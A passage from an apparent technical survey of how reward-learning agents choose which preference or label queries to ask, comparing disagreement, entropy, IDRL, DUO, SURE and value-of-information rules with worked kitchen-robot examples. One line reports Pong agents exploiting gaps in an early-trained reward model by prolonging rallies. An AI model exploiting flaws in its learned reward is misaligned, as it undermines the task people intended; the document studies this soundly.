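Suppose the kitchen robot puts the cup on the shelf in clip A and bumps into a chair in clip B. If the reward model predicts total rewards of 3 and 1, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to the person choosing A. The training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

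Training raises the chosen clip's total and lowers the other's, with a strength of 1 − P. In the example, the strength is 0.12 if the person picks A and 0.88 if they pick B. The model therefore learns little from an answer it expected, which is the basic reason for asking about pairs it can't predict.

The zero point of the reward cannot be determined from comparisons between clips of the same length, because adding the same number to the reward of every step leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and spread before the agent trained on them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which turns P into 0.9P + 0.05. Without this assumption, one careless click on an obvious pair could produce an enormous loss.

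### Asking about the pairs that divide the ensemble

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the person's answers. To choose questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs as the person would see. Each model predicted the person's choice for every pair, and the system kept the tenth of the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. The models were small networks, so training three of them took little compute, unlike training reward models built from large language models.

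To test the criterion, they ran the same system with randomly chosen pairs. They also ran a version with one reward model and random pairs, which separates the benefit of averaging three models from the benefit of selecting questions. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers, 700 in each robot task and 5,500 in each Atari game. They did five runs per robot task and, with one exception, three per game.

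In some tasks, the agent performed worse when comparisons were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but do not name the tasks, and they show the results as learning curves without listing final scores. They call the criterion a crude approximation and say that choosing by the value of information would be better.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the system asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the parts it had missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

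Christiano and colleagues also reported that about 5,000 labels took five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same run cost about $25. They concluded that cutting the number of queries further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on using people without special training, since an expert's time would cost more.

### Six simulated teachers and six ways to choose

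A program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward is a poor stand-in for a person, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, used six simulated teachers.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward |
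| Mistake | Answers like the oracle but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Rejects a pair if neither clip shows good enough behaviour |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two clips have similar rewards |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |

In the walking tasks, each clip had 50 steps, so the myopic teacher gave the first step less than 1% of the weight it gave the last.

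They compared six sampling schemes. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. Disagreement picks the pairs with the highest variance across three reward models, and entropy picks those where a single prediction is closest to 50:50. Coverage spreads the questions out so that every candidate pair is close to one the teacher sees, based on the states in the clips. It doesn't take uncertainty into account. The last two schemes shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy, then apply coverage to the shortlist.

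All six schemes ran with PEBBLE, an algorithm that first has the agent explore varied behaviour without any reward. PEBBLE updates the rewards of all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

Disagreement and entropy gave the best results, while coverage did no better than uniform sampling and made selection slower. However, Lee and colleagues compared the schemes using one learning algorithm and only one of their four tasks, Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They plot the averages of ten runs with 95% confidence intervals but report no test of whether the lead over uniform sampling exceeds the variation between seeds.

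Disagreement and entropy also led to more ties from the Equal teacher than the other schemes did, but the agents still earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly uncertain pairs are informative for the reward model even when the answer is a tie. If one ensemble member strongly favours the first clip and another strongly favours the second, a tie corrects both members.

Changing the schedule to ask more questions early or late made little difference in most tasks. The quality of the answers mattered more. Agents often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers, and a standard remedy for wrong labels barely helped.

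### Recorded tasks that need a reward

Shin and colleagues compared criteria on recorded behaviour, where the agent generates no new clips and every criterion can draw on the same data. Because agents do well on many of these benchmarks even with a meaningless reward, the researchers first looked for tasks in which a zero or constant reward lowered the score by about 20% or more, and found five.

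The table puts all scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an agent trained on the true rewards. The first column of scores, calculated from the published results, gives the higher of the scores for the zero and constant rewards. The other columns are averages of three runs in which a program answered the queries.

| Task | Meaningless reward | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
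|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Traffic merging | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The HalfCheetah running-robot task and the kitchen task only just pass the check. An agent with no information about the reward scores 80 in one and 75 in the other, so these tasks are weak tests of a reward model's quality. The two mazes and the traffic task are much better tests. Disagreement scored 15 points higher than random pairs in both mazes and 21 points lower in traffic merging. In Shin and colleagues' results, disagreement beat random pairs in four of the five tasks, although they write in their discussion that it did so in all five.

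Disagreement's largest lead in the study, 176 to 104, came in a HalfCheetah task that failed the check. In that task, agents trained on a constant reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward.

Three runs are too few to rule out luck. In an appendix, Shin and colleagues average the same experiments again, giving less weight to the highest and lowest runs. With this weighting, disagreement's lead shrinks from 15 points to 7 in the small maze, from 15 to less than 1 in the medium maze, and from 18 to 2 in HalfCheetah. In the kitchen task it grows from 25 to 63. Since the gaps change this much with the averaging method, single runs must account for a large part of them.

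The result also depends on the algorithm that trains the agent. The scores above come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high rewards. With conservative Q-learning, another standard algorithm, random pairs scored higher than disagreement in both mazes (87.0 versus 54.8 and 41.1 versus 33.1). Information gain scored higher than either, with 100.4 and 115.4.

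The evidence for disagreement is stronger when it is judged by the accuracy of the reward model. After ten rounds of questions, disagreement produced a reward model that was more accurate on held-out pairs than random selection did in all six tasks that Shin and colleagues checked. In the medium maze, the reward model predicted 78% of the choices correctly with disagreement and 69% with random pairs. In traffic merging the figures were 88% and 84%, but the agent with the more accurate reward model performed worse, so learning the reward better does not always improve the policy.

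The results also depended on how uncertainty was estimated. Shin and colleagues also measured disagreement by running a single network 30 times with dropout. With advantage-weighted regression, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random in four of the five tasks.

Even their ensemble of seven gives a coarse ranking. The score p(1−p) depends only on how the seven votes split, so it can take just four values: 0, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.24. A large pool may contain thousands of pairs with a four-to-three split, and the criterion gives them all the same score.

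Selecting questions by disagreement helped most when the reward model had already learned something but not too much. In HalfCheetah, its lead was largest after 50 initial random questions and smaller after 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few for a useful estimate of disagreement, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selection.

Shin and colleagues also tried human answers in the medium maze. Six people each judged 100 random pairs, and each criterion then chose 15 of those pairs for training. On the task's own scale, where the true reward gives 134.6, random selection averaged 119.8 and disagreement 117.3. With all 600 answers in one pool, the two scored almost the same, at 122.5 and 122.6. They attribute this to the size of the pool, since picking the best 15 of 100 pairs leaves much less room for improvement than picking them from a huge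 set of recordings.

### Ten versions of the same question

All pairs are scored with the reward models before any new answer arrives, so if the person receives the ten highest-ranked pairs together, all ten may be about the same thing.

The kitchen robot's two predictors gave probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 on whether the cup should stand upright. Suppose the recordings contain thirty pairs of clips that show an upright cup in one clip and an upside-down cup in the other. Each pair has an information gain of 0.53 bits, and they fill the top thirty places in the ranking.

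The scores of the first ten questions add up to 5.3 bits, but the robot has only 1 bit of uncertainty about which predictor is right, so the ten answers together cannot provide more than 1 bit. Once the person has answered the first question, the second would provide only 0.21 bits. A question about something else, such as whether the gripper may touch the rim, would then be more useful even if its score were only 0.3 bits, but it is ranked thirty-first.

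The obvious solution is to retrain the reward models and rank the pairs again after each question. Shin and colleagues did this in the mazes when a program gave the answers. With people, they could not retrain the ensemble quickly enough between questions, so they collected 100 answers from each person in advance. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Quadruped, an agent with a budget of 2,000 queries asked 200 at a time. Near-duplicates are less of a problem with random pairs, which contain them only as often as the recordings do.

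Coverage was supposed to prevent such repetition, so its poor results on Quadruped are surprising. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, who presented the query selection method *DUO* in 2025, offer a possible explanation. A robot can fail in many ways that look different but are about equally bad. A method that spreads its queries over different-looking states may therefore use many of them on different kinds of failure.

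DUO instead represents each pair by the difference between its two clips' predicted rewards at each step. It groups similar pairs with a standard clustering method and queries only the pair nearest the centre of each group. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this representation may miss some features of the clips. For example, if the reward model has not yet learned that spilling matters, two clips that differ only in a spill will look identical.

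### Uncertain questions about abandoned behaviour

An agent's stored experience includes what it did before it became competent. Early in training, the kitchen robot may have driven into the wall hundreds of times, sometimes with its left side and sometimes with its right. The reward models may disagree strongly about which is worse because the person has never compared the two. Ranking pairs by disagreement will then put these near the top, although the robot no longer goes near the wall and the person's answer wouldn't change what it does.

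Feng and colleagues attribute this to how the policy learns. The policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, depends on the states and actions that the current policy produces, so a better reward estimate for other states and actions does not make the gradient more accurate.

DUO favours recordings that the current policy might have produced. For each recorded trajectory, meaning one whole attempt at the task, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the recorded actions:

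O = Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

It then measures how many standard deviations O lies above the average for all stored trajectories. It never selects trajectories below the average, and it selects the others with probability proportional to this distance. If three trajectories lie at −1, 0.5 and 1.5, their probabilities are 0%, 25% and 75%. An old trajectory can still be selected if the agent would act the same way today.

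DUO cuts random clips from these trajectories and pairs them up. It discards any pair on which all the reward models favour the same clip, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, so predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give a score of 0.7. Feng and colleagues prefer this gap to variance because it works well with only three models. They reject entropy because it also selects pairs that are inherently hard to judge, which burdens the person comparing them.

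Asking only about current behaviour can trap the agent in an error, much as a confident policy can. If the reward model wrongly gives the shelf a low value, the robot stops going there, and recordings of the shelf become less and less likely to be selected. The agent may then never ask the question that would correct the error. DUO relies on the agent's ordinary exploration to prevent this.

### What on-policy and varied questions added

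Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. They compared it with PEBBLE, which it builds on, and with four other methods derived from PEBBLE. One of these, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), uses reward disagreement as an exploration bonus, so the disagreement affects where the agent goes rather than what it asks.

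With the same query budgets, DUO had the best or nearly the best final results in all seven tasks. In Cheetah Run, it finished slightly behind QPA, which also favours current behaviour, but by using only recent recordings. In Door Open, a robot-arm task, all the methods finished at a similar level, but DUO needed about 2,760 queries while the others used almost their whole budget. The paper gives that budget as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another.

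Part of this advantage came from spreading questions over a longer stretch of training. DUO removes near-duplicates, so it asks fewer questions in each session and the same budget lasts longer. When Feng and colleagues also spread out the other methods' questions on Quadruped, all of those methods improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Users of the other methods could therefore get some of the benefit by asking fewer questions at a time.

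Removing any one of DUO's three parts (the preference for current behaviour, the uncertainty ranking or the clustering) made the results worse. However, the main comparison does not include a version of PEBBLE that chooses pairs at random, so it shows that DUO improves on existing methods but not how much of the improvement random pairs from recent behaviour would have achieved.

In a small test, one human teacher who knew the task answered 150 questions for each of two agents. The goal was for a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten final attempts, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly managed to stand up. The difference is large, but the test involved only one teacher and one task.

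### Entropy in last place

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine question selection with planning. Their agent learns ensembles of models that predict rewards, the next state and long-term value. While it still has queries left, it plans its actions by imagining different futures and favours those with high predicted reward or high uncertainty. It also chooses its questions optimistically. For each pair, every reward model gives a probability p that the person will prefer the first clip, and the score is

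score = mean(p) + standard deviation(p)

The agent ranks pairs from all its stored experience and asks about those with the highest scores, to focus its questions on behaviour that is both promising and uncertain.

The printed formula does not quite do that. If four reward models all give a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.99, although the answer is almost certain. If two of them give 0.1 and two give 0.9, the score is 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.96, so this pair ranks lower, even though the agent would learn far more from it. The score also depends on which clip comes first, since swapping the clips in the first pair lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.01. A high probability only means that the first clip looks better than the second, so both may show bad behaviour.

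Even so, the rule worked well in experiments on ten robot-arm tasks with a simulated teacher. In a direct comparison on some of the harder tasks, it consistently beat disagreement and entropy. Entropy did worst of all in Door Open, with an average success rate of 0.1% over the course of training. The standard error at the end was 20 percentage points, which is what five runs would give if one ended at 100% success and the other four at 0%, so entropy may have failed in most runs but not all.

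This is hard to reconcile with Quadruped, where entropy was one of the two best schemes. One possible reason is that a robot arm spends much of its early training far from the door. Two clips of an arm waving in empty space have almost the same predicted reward, so the predicted choice is close to 50:50 and the entropy is near its maximum. The agent could use much of its query budget on such pairs. A walking robot earns some reward from almost any movement, and with PEBBLE it had already learned varied behaviour before the first query.

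Nabail and colleagues also ran their full method with optimistic selection switched off. The average success rate over the ten tasks fell from 76.1% to 69.3%. The drop was largest in Sweep Into, from 36.4% to 11.2%, and less than two points in Door Open, from 70.7% to 68.9%, where entropy almost always failed. Most of these drops are small compared with the variation between runs, but success fell in all ten tasks, which would be unlikely by chance. The description of this test leaves out which rule replaced optimistic selection, so it is not clear that the full method was compared with random pairs.

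## Reward uncertainty weighted by its effect on the policy

An agent can be very unsure about a reward that doesn't affect what it should do, as in Krueger and colleagues' long-Y corridor. Their value-of-information formula gives such rewards no weight, but it suits only small problems in which the agent can quickly recompute its best policy. Later methods use the same idea but replace the exact value with an estimate that is practical for robots and large datasets.

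### Questions that separate two policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food without knowing which foods its owner likes. It has time for a short trip, and only two routes could be the best. The robot would collect the cherry on both routes and the pear on neither, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

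Their method, IDRL, maintains a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after each answer. The agent chooses a question in three steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from the distribution and trains a policy for each. Any of these policies could plausibly be the best.
2. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty the most.

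Lindner and colleagues decided against maximising information about which policy is best. An agent doing this would have to track a distribution over all possible policies and would waste questions telling apart policies with almost the same return.

The calculation is exact if the reward model is a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. Let v list, for each state, the first policy's expected visits minus the second's, and let C be the covariance matrix of the rewards. Then

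Var[G(π₁) − G(π₂)] = vᵀCv

The agent picks the two policies with the largest variance. If it then asks for the reward of state s, and the answer has noise variance n, the variance falls by

((Cv)ₛ)² / (Cₛₛ + n)

Suppose the kitchen robot has two candidate routes to the shelf. Both pass through the doorway once. The first then spends two steps on the rug, and the second spends one step beside the chair. Neither enters the corner. If the marks are uncorrelated and there is no discounting, the variance of the difference between their returns is 2² × 4 + 1² × 1 = 17.

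| Place | Difference in visits | Variance of the mark | Variance of the difference in return after an exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Rug | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Chair | −1 | 1 | 16 |
| Corner | 0 | 16 | 17 |

If the robot chose its questions only by information gain about the reward, it would ask about the corner first and the doorway second, though neither answer would help it choose a route. With IDRL it asks about the rug, which resolves most of the uncertainty about which route is better. If the person's marks for the rug have a noise variance of 4, one answer lowers the variance by 8² / (4 + 4) = 8, to 9, so the robot might ask again.

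Asking about a place the robot never visits can be worthwhile if the reward there is correlated with the reward in a place it does visit. For example, if the corner has the same carpet as the rug, and the model assumes that the same surface always earns the same reward, asking about the corner is as useful as asking about the rug. The formulas also work for ratings of whole clips and, approximately, for comparisons between clips.

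The rule does not account for which policy has the higher expected return. It ranks a difference in return of 20 with a standard deviation of 4 above a difference of 0 with a standard deviation of 3, although the first comparison is practically settled. Retraining the candidate policies after each answer should largely prevent this, because a policy that is almost certainly worse than another will rarely be the best for a newly drawn reward function. But training policies is also the part of the method that takes the most computation.

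### Fewer questions for more computing

A program answered the questions in all of Lindner and colleagues' tests. In small grids with scattered objects, IDRL found better policies than random querying or plain information gain did with the same number of questions. In a driving simulation, it was only slightly better than plain information gain.

The largest gains came in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The agent asked for ratings of clips recorded along the whole corridor. The table shows the regret after 20 questions, meaning how far the final policy's return fell short of the best.

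| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random querying | 11.8 | 15 |
| Plain information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Plain information gain did no better than random querying because both spread their queries over the whole corridor. With IDRL, the agent first asked about clips near the start, then about clips further along as its policy improved and it travelled further. A full IDRL run took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the other rules. Updating the candidates only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but lost much of the benefit.

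For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues train a neural network on comparisons and treat only its last layer as uncertain, so the Gaussian formulas still apply. They tested this version of IDRL on eight standard simulated-robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task. On average, it learned good policies faster than random querying and plain information gain, but it took about 80 hours of computing instead of 20. It did clearly better on some tasks, such as the one-legged Hopper, and worse than random querying on a few, including HalfCheetah, a running robot. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the HalfCheetah result, because they tuned only on that task.

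Part of the average gain came from a better pool of questions. The IDRL agent could ask about clips from its candidate policies, which the other agents did not have. Removing those clips made IDRL worse in most tasks.

IDRL usually produces a reward model with larger errors over the whole environment, because the agent never asks about places that its plausible policies treat alike. Lindner and colleagues warn that such a model may not suit a different environment. For example, the unexplored corner of the kitchen may matter once someone moves the furniture.

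### A bound on what missing labels can cost

An agent learning from a fixed set of recorded steps cannot try out its policies and can only choose which steps to label with a reward. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) work out how much the missing labels can harm the final policy.

They describe each state and action by a list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty σ of the reward model is given by

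σ²(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)

where Λ is the identity matrix multiplied by a constant λ, plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled steps. In the simplest case, each place has its own feature and λ is 1. A place with n labels then has σ² = 1/(1 + n), so the uncertainty starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 after one label and 0.1 after nine. It depends only on which steps have labels, not on what the labels were. Noisy answers therefore cannot make the agent keep asking about the same thing.

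The agent trains on a cautious reward, the model's prediction minus a multiple α of σ, with zero as the minimum. With high probability, the policy π it learns satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Γ + (2α / (1 − γ)) · √(average of σ² over the steps of π*)

where J is the expected return and π* is the best policy. In words, the loss is at most a fixed amount Γ, which depends on the recorded data, plus an amount proportional to the reward model's typical uncertainty along the best policy's path.

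The proof adds up three possible losses. The cautious reward is never above the true one, so the learned policy earns at least what the model predicts. The learning algorithm comes within Γ of the best return possible under the cautious reward. The cautious reward can undervalue the best policy by at most 2ασ at each step of its path. Labels can reduce only this last loss, and only if they lower σ along that path.

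### Multiplying reachability by uncertainty

Because the agent is still learning the best policy, Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, uses the current policy as a guide to where the best one would lead. It takes the recorded steps with the highest estimated values as temporary targets and favours steps from which the current policy is likely to reach them.

To measure this, the agent uses successor features, the discounted sum of the features it expects to encounter from a given step onwards:

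ψ(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + … ]

If each place has its own feature, ψ lists the expected number of visits to each place, with later visits counting for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that will reach the shelf once, in three steps, has a value of 0.73 for the shelf. One that is ten steps away has 0.35, and one that will never get there has 0. The agent multiplies ψ by the features of each target, averages the results and rescales them into a probability for each unlabelled step. It then mixes in a 10% share based on how often situations occur in the data, in case the targets are wrong. If ρ is the resulting probability, the score is

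score = ρ · σ² / (1 + σ²)

Here is how the score might work in the kitchen:

| Place | Labels so far | σ² | ρ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the shelf | 9 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.055 |
| Doorway | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Corner | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

The combined score is highest at the doorway. Reachability is highest in front of the shelf, which already has nine labels, and uncertainty is highest in the corner, which hardly matters.

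The score approximates how much a label lowers the average uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues derive the exact amount, which in this simple case is ρσ⁴/(1 + σ²). The exact version also ranks the doorway first, but it puts the corner above the shelf because it gives less weight to places that already have labels. Their guarantee of steady improvement applies to the exact version with a fixed ρ, not to SURE, where ρ changes as the agent learns.

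The two versions were compared on small artificial problems that satisfy all the assumptions of the theory. With 48 states, both needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return available with full feedback, and random querying needed 132. All the label counts in this test are four plus a power of two, which suggests that performance was checked only at those points. The two versions could therefore differ by a few labels and still have the same recorded count.

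### Labels needed in the mazes and HalfCheetah

Zhang and colleagues then tested SURE in larger tasks, where the features had to be learned and the theory is not guaranteed to hold. The table shows the percentage of labels needed to reach 95% of the full-feedback return. Each result comes from 50 runs, and every rule used the same reward model and learning algorithm.

| Rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
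|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability alone | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Uncertainty alone | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Random querying | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

The large maze has about 4 million recorded steps, so SURE needed roughly 6,000 labels and random querying about 115,000. This is some of the strongest evidence that a query criterion can beat random querying by a wide margin, although 6,000 labels is still a lot of work for a person.

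In the large maze, neither reachability nor uncertainty alone was much better than random querying, but their product needed about a nineteenth of the labels. Reachability alone reached 80% of the full-feedback return with 0.16% of the labels, but needed 2.51% to reach 95%. This is probably because its score does not fall as labels accumulate, so the agent keeps labelling the same stretch of the route. In a separate maze test, reachability worked better when the existing labels were well spread out, and uncertainty worked better when they were bunched together.

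IDRL came second in both mazes but was only slightly better than random querying in HalfCheetah, where querying by uncertainty alone came second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to how well the agent can estimate returns. In a maze, the state is a position and a velocity, and the only reward is at the goal. A few labels are enough to tell which policies reach it, so the IDRL agent can ask about the steps that distinguish those policies. An agent using uncertainty alone asks about many parts of the maze that no good route crosses.

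HalfCheetah has 17 state variables and six motors, and returns are much harder to estimate from a few labels. If the estimates are wrong, the IDRL agent chooses queries that distinguish between the wrong policies. Querying by uncertainty alone avoids this problem because it doesn't use return estimates. It probably also wastes fewer labels in HalfCheetah, because the reward depends on the robot's speed at every step and almost any label is informative.

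Lindner and colleagues' own HalfCheetah result is consistent with this, although their agent could run its policies. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the IDRL agent had to estimate returns from the recorded data, so the comparison may be unfair to the original method.

SURE also relies on estimated values, but only to choose its targets. If the estimates are wrong, the uncertainty factor and the 10% share still direct some labels elsewhere. SURE's results also held up when Zhang and colleagues tested it with two other learning algorithms. With these, it needed between about a fourteenth and a quarter of the labels random querying needed to reach 90%.

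SURE's advantage over random querying depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach 80% of the full-feedback return in HalfCheetah, SURE needed 0.30% of the labels and random querying needed 0.36%. SURE also needed 0.36% when it started with 400 random labels instead of 64. Much of the first 80% may require little information about the reward, because agents trained on a meaningless reward did about that well in Shin and colleagues' tests on other HalfCheetah recordings. Even so, IDRL needed 2.20% of the labels, about six times as many as random querying.

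The agent retrains its policy after every 64 labels, so it retrains more than 90 times for 6,000 labels. In the large maze, SURE used about 20 times as much computing as random querying but needed only about a thirtieth of the labels to reach 90%. This is worthwhile if a person or a laboratory test supplies each label, but not if labels cost little more than the computing. SURE took about 5% longer to run than IDRL.

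### When labels cannot train a reward model

SURE grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that cannot store individual rewards to train a reward model. The agent chooses which states to label, and the learning algorithm treats each missing reward as zero or as the lowest possible reward. The agent therefore cannot use a label to estimate the rewards of similar states.

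The table compares three simple rules for choosing which states to label. The first samples states in proportion to how often they appear in the data, which is close to labelling random steps. The second gives every state the same chance. The third, guided sampling, starts like the first but increasingly favours states that lead directly to the one with the highest estimated value. The returns are averages over 100 runs with 30% of the states labelled. The last column, calculated from the published gaps, gives the return for the best possible choice of states.

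| Task | By frequency | Equal chance | Guided | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| CliffWalk | −463 | −1,275 | −370 | −84 |
| TwoRooms | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

No rule for sampling states was best in every task. In TwoRooms, the agent must pass through a narrow doorway that rarely appears in the data, and giving every state an equal chance of being sampled worked best. In CliffWalk, where a wrong step brings a large penalty, sampling the states that the current policy visits raised the return to −93, close to the best possible. The same change made little difference in the other three tasks.

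The three simple rules fell well short of the best possible choice of states in every task. In Graph, Tree and TwoRooms, labelling the right 30% of states was about as good as labelling nearly all of them. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the best sets included states along the best route, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and states with penalties.

Finding such a set is hard. Adding one state at a time, choosing whichever most improves the resulting policy, came close to the best choice. But the agent has to train a policy for every candidate and learn its true return, and such feedback is scarce. Guided sampling needs neither, but it looks only one step back from a single state. In the large maze, Zhang and colleagues found that a version of it needed 3.28% of the labels to reach 95%, more than random querying needed. Successor features let the SURE agent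 look many steps ahead.

### Robots that ask when an answer is worth having

A robot working beside a person can estimate the value of a question just before it acts. In the method of Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, the robot practises many versions of a task in advance and learns Q-values for each. On the job, it doesn't know which version the person wants, so it keeps a probability for each one. It can ask which of two actions the person prefers. The value of a question is

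value = (average over answers of maxₐ E[Q(s,a) | answer]) − maxₐ E[Q(s,a)]

As in the earlier expected-gain method, the robot asks its most valuable question only if the value exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the robot thinks the cup is equally likely to belong on either of two shelves. Turning towards the correct shelf is worth 10 and turning towards the other is worth 2, so either turn is worth 6 on average. If the person's answer is right 90% of the time, turning towards the shelf the answer indicates is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so the question is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2. A few steps earlier, the robot is just as uncertain about the shelf, but the question is worth nothing because driving forward is the best action for both shelves.

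The formula printed in the paper finds the best action separately for each version of the task, then averages the results. By Bayes' rule, this gives every question a value of zero. The surrounding text describes the calculation above, which the experiments presumably used.

In a study of simulated driving, 22 people answered questions from three versions of the system without knowing which was which. The uncertainty version asked whenever the estimated value of its best action varied widely across the possible tasks.

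| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question as on the previous step | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at important points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertainty version's questions were repeats, probably because the answers did not bring its uncertainty below the threshold. It also did much worse than random querying in a set of grid worlds, where the unknown goal made the robot uncertain almost everywhere, including places where the next move didn't depend on the goal. Myers and colleagues add that a fixed rule can leave a robot stuck in a state where it needs to ask but never will, whereas a random rule eventually asks.

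The study does not show how much of the benefit came from timing, because the value rule also chose which two actions to compare, while the other two versions always compared the two actions with the highest expected values. The method also assumes that people answer immediately, which is hard for someone in a moving car.

### Asking about what a demonstration left out

All these rules fail if the robot is confident about something it has learned wrongly. This often happens because people cannot pay attention to everything when they demonstrate a task, a problem that *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses. For example, someone who concentrates on keeping a mug upright may let it pass close to another person, and the robot may wrongly learn that the distance doesn't matter.

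The robot models the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from people, an approach common in robotics research. It draws many possible sets of weights from its beliefs and uses them like the members of an ensemble. It then asks the person to compare the two movements for which an answer would give the most information about the weights. But if its beliefs come from a flawed demonstration, the robot uses its first questions to correct them.

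Merker and colleagues start from an existing technique that sorts features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its beliefs about the first group, discards them for the second and assumes weights near zero for the third. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual information-gain rule picks questions about them.

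In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. It also learned faster than random querying. However, correcting the beliefs changes both what the robot learns and what it asks. Merker and colleagues did not test corrected beliefs with random questions, so better questions may account for only part of the gain. When they kept the flawed beliefs and only directed the questions at the neglected features, the robot learned more slowly.

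The robot also told people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the combination worked best. The robot in this study knew exactly which features had been neglected, which it would normally have to infer. In the simulations, treating a well-taught feature as neglected discarded good information and made the robot perform worse at the start.

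Explanations can also lead a robot to give too much weight to the feature they describe. With one neglected feature, the simulated robot improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers covered only that feature, so the robot kept increasing its weight and never learned how to balance it against the others. One participant noticed the same problem and wasn't sure how much the feature should count relative to the others.

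## Uncertainty estimates for language reward models

Merker and colleagues' robot could be unsure about only a few named features, such as the tilt of a mug. A reward model for a chatbot has to score any answer to any request, and nobody can list all the features that matter. Developers therefore start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large amount of text. The body of the network turns a request and an answer into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and a small final part, called the head, turns the embedding into a reward. Developers then fine-tune the network on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for clips of robots.

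Pretraining greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but collecting them still takes a lot of human labor. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that one person would need about four years to make 100,000 comparisons between summaries at five minutes each. An agent could save people much of that work if its reward model had a reliable measure of its own epistemic uncertainty.

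### An ensemble that did no better than random querying

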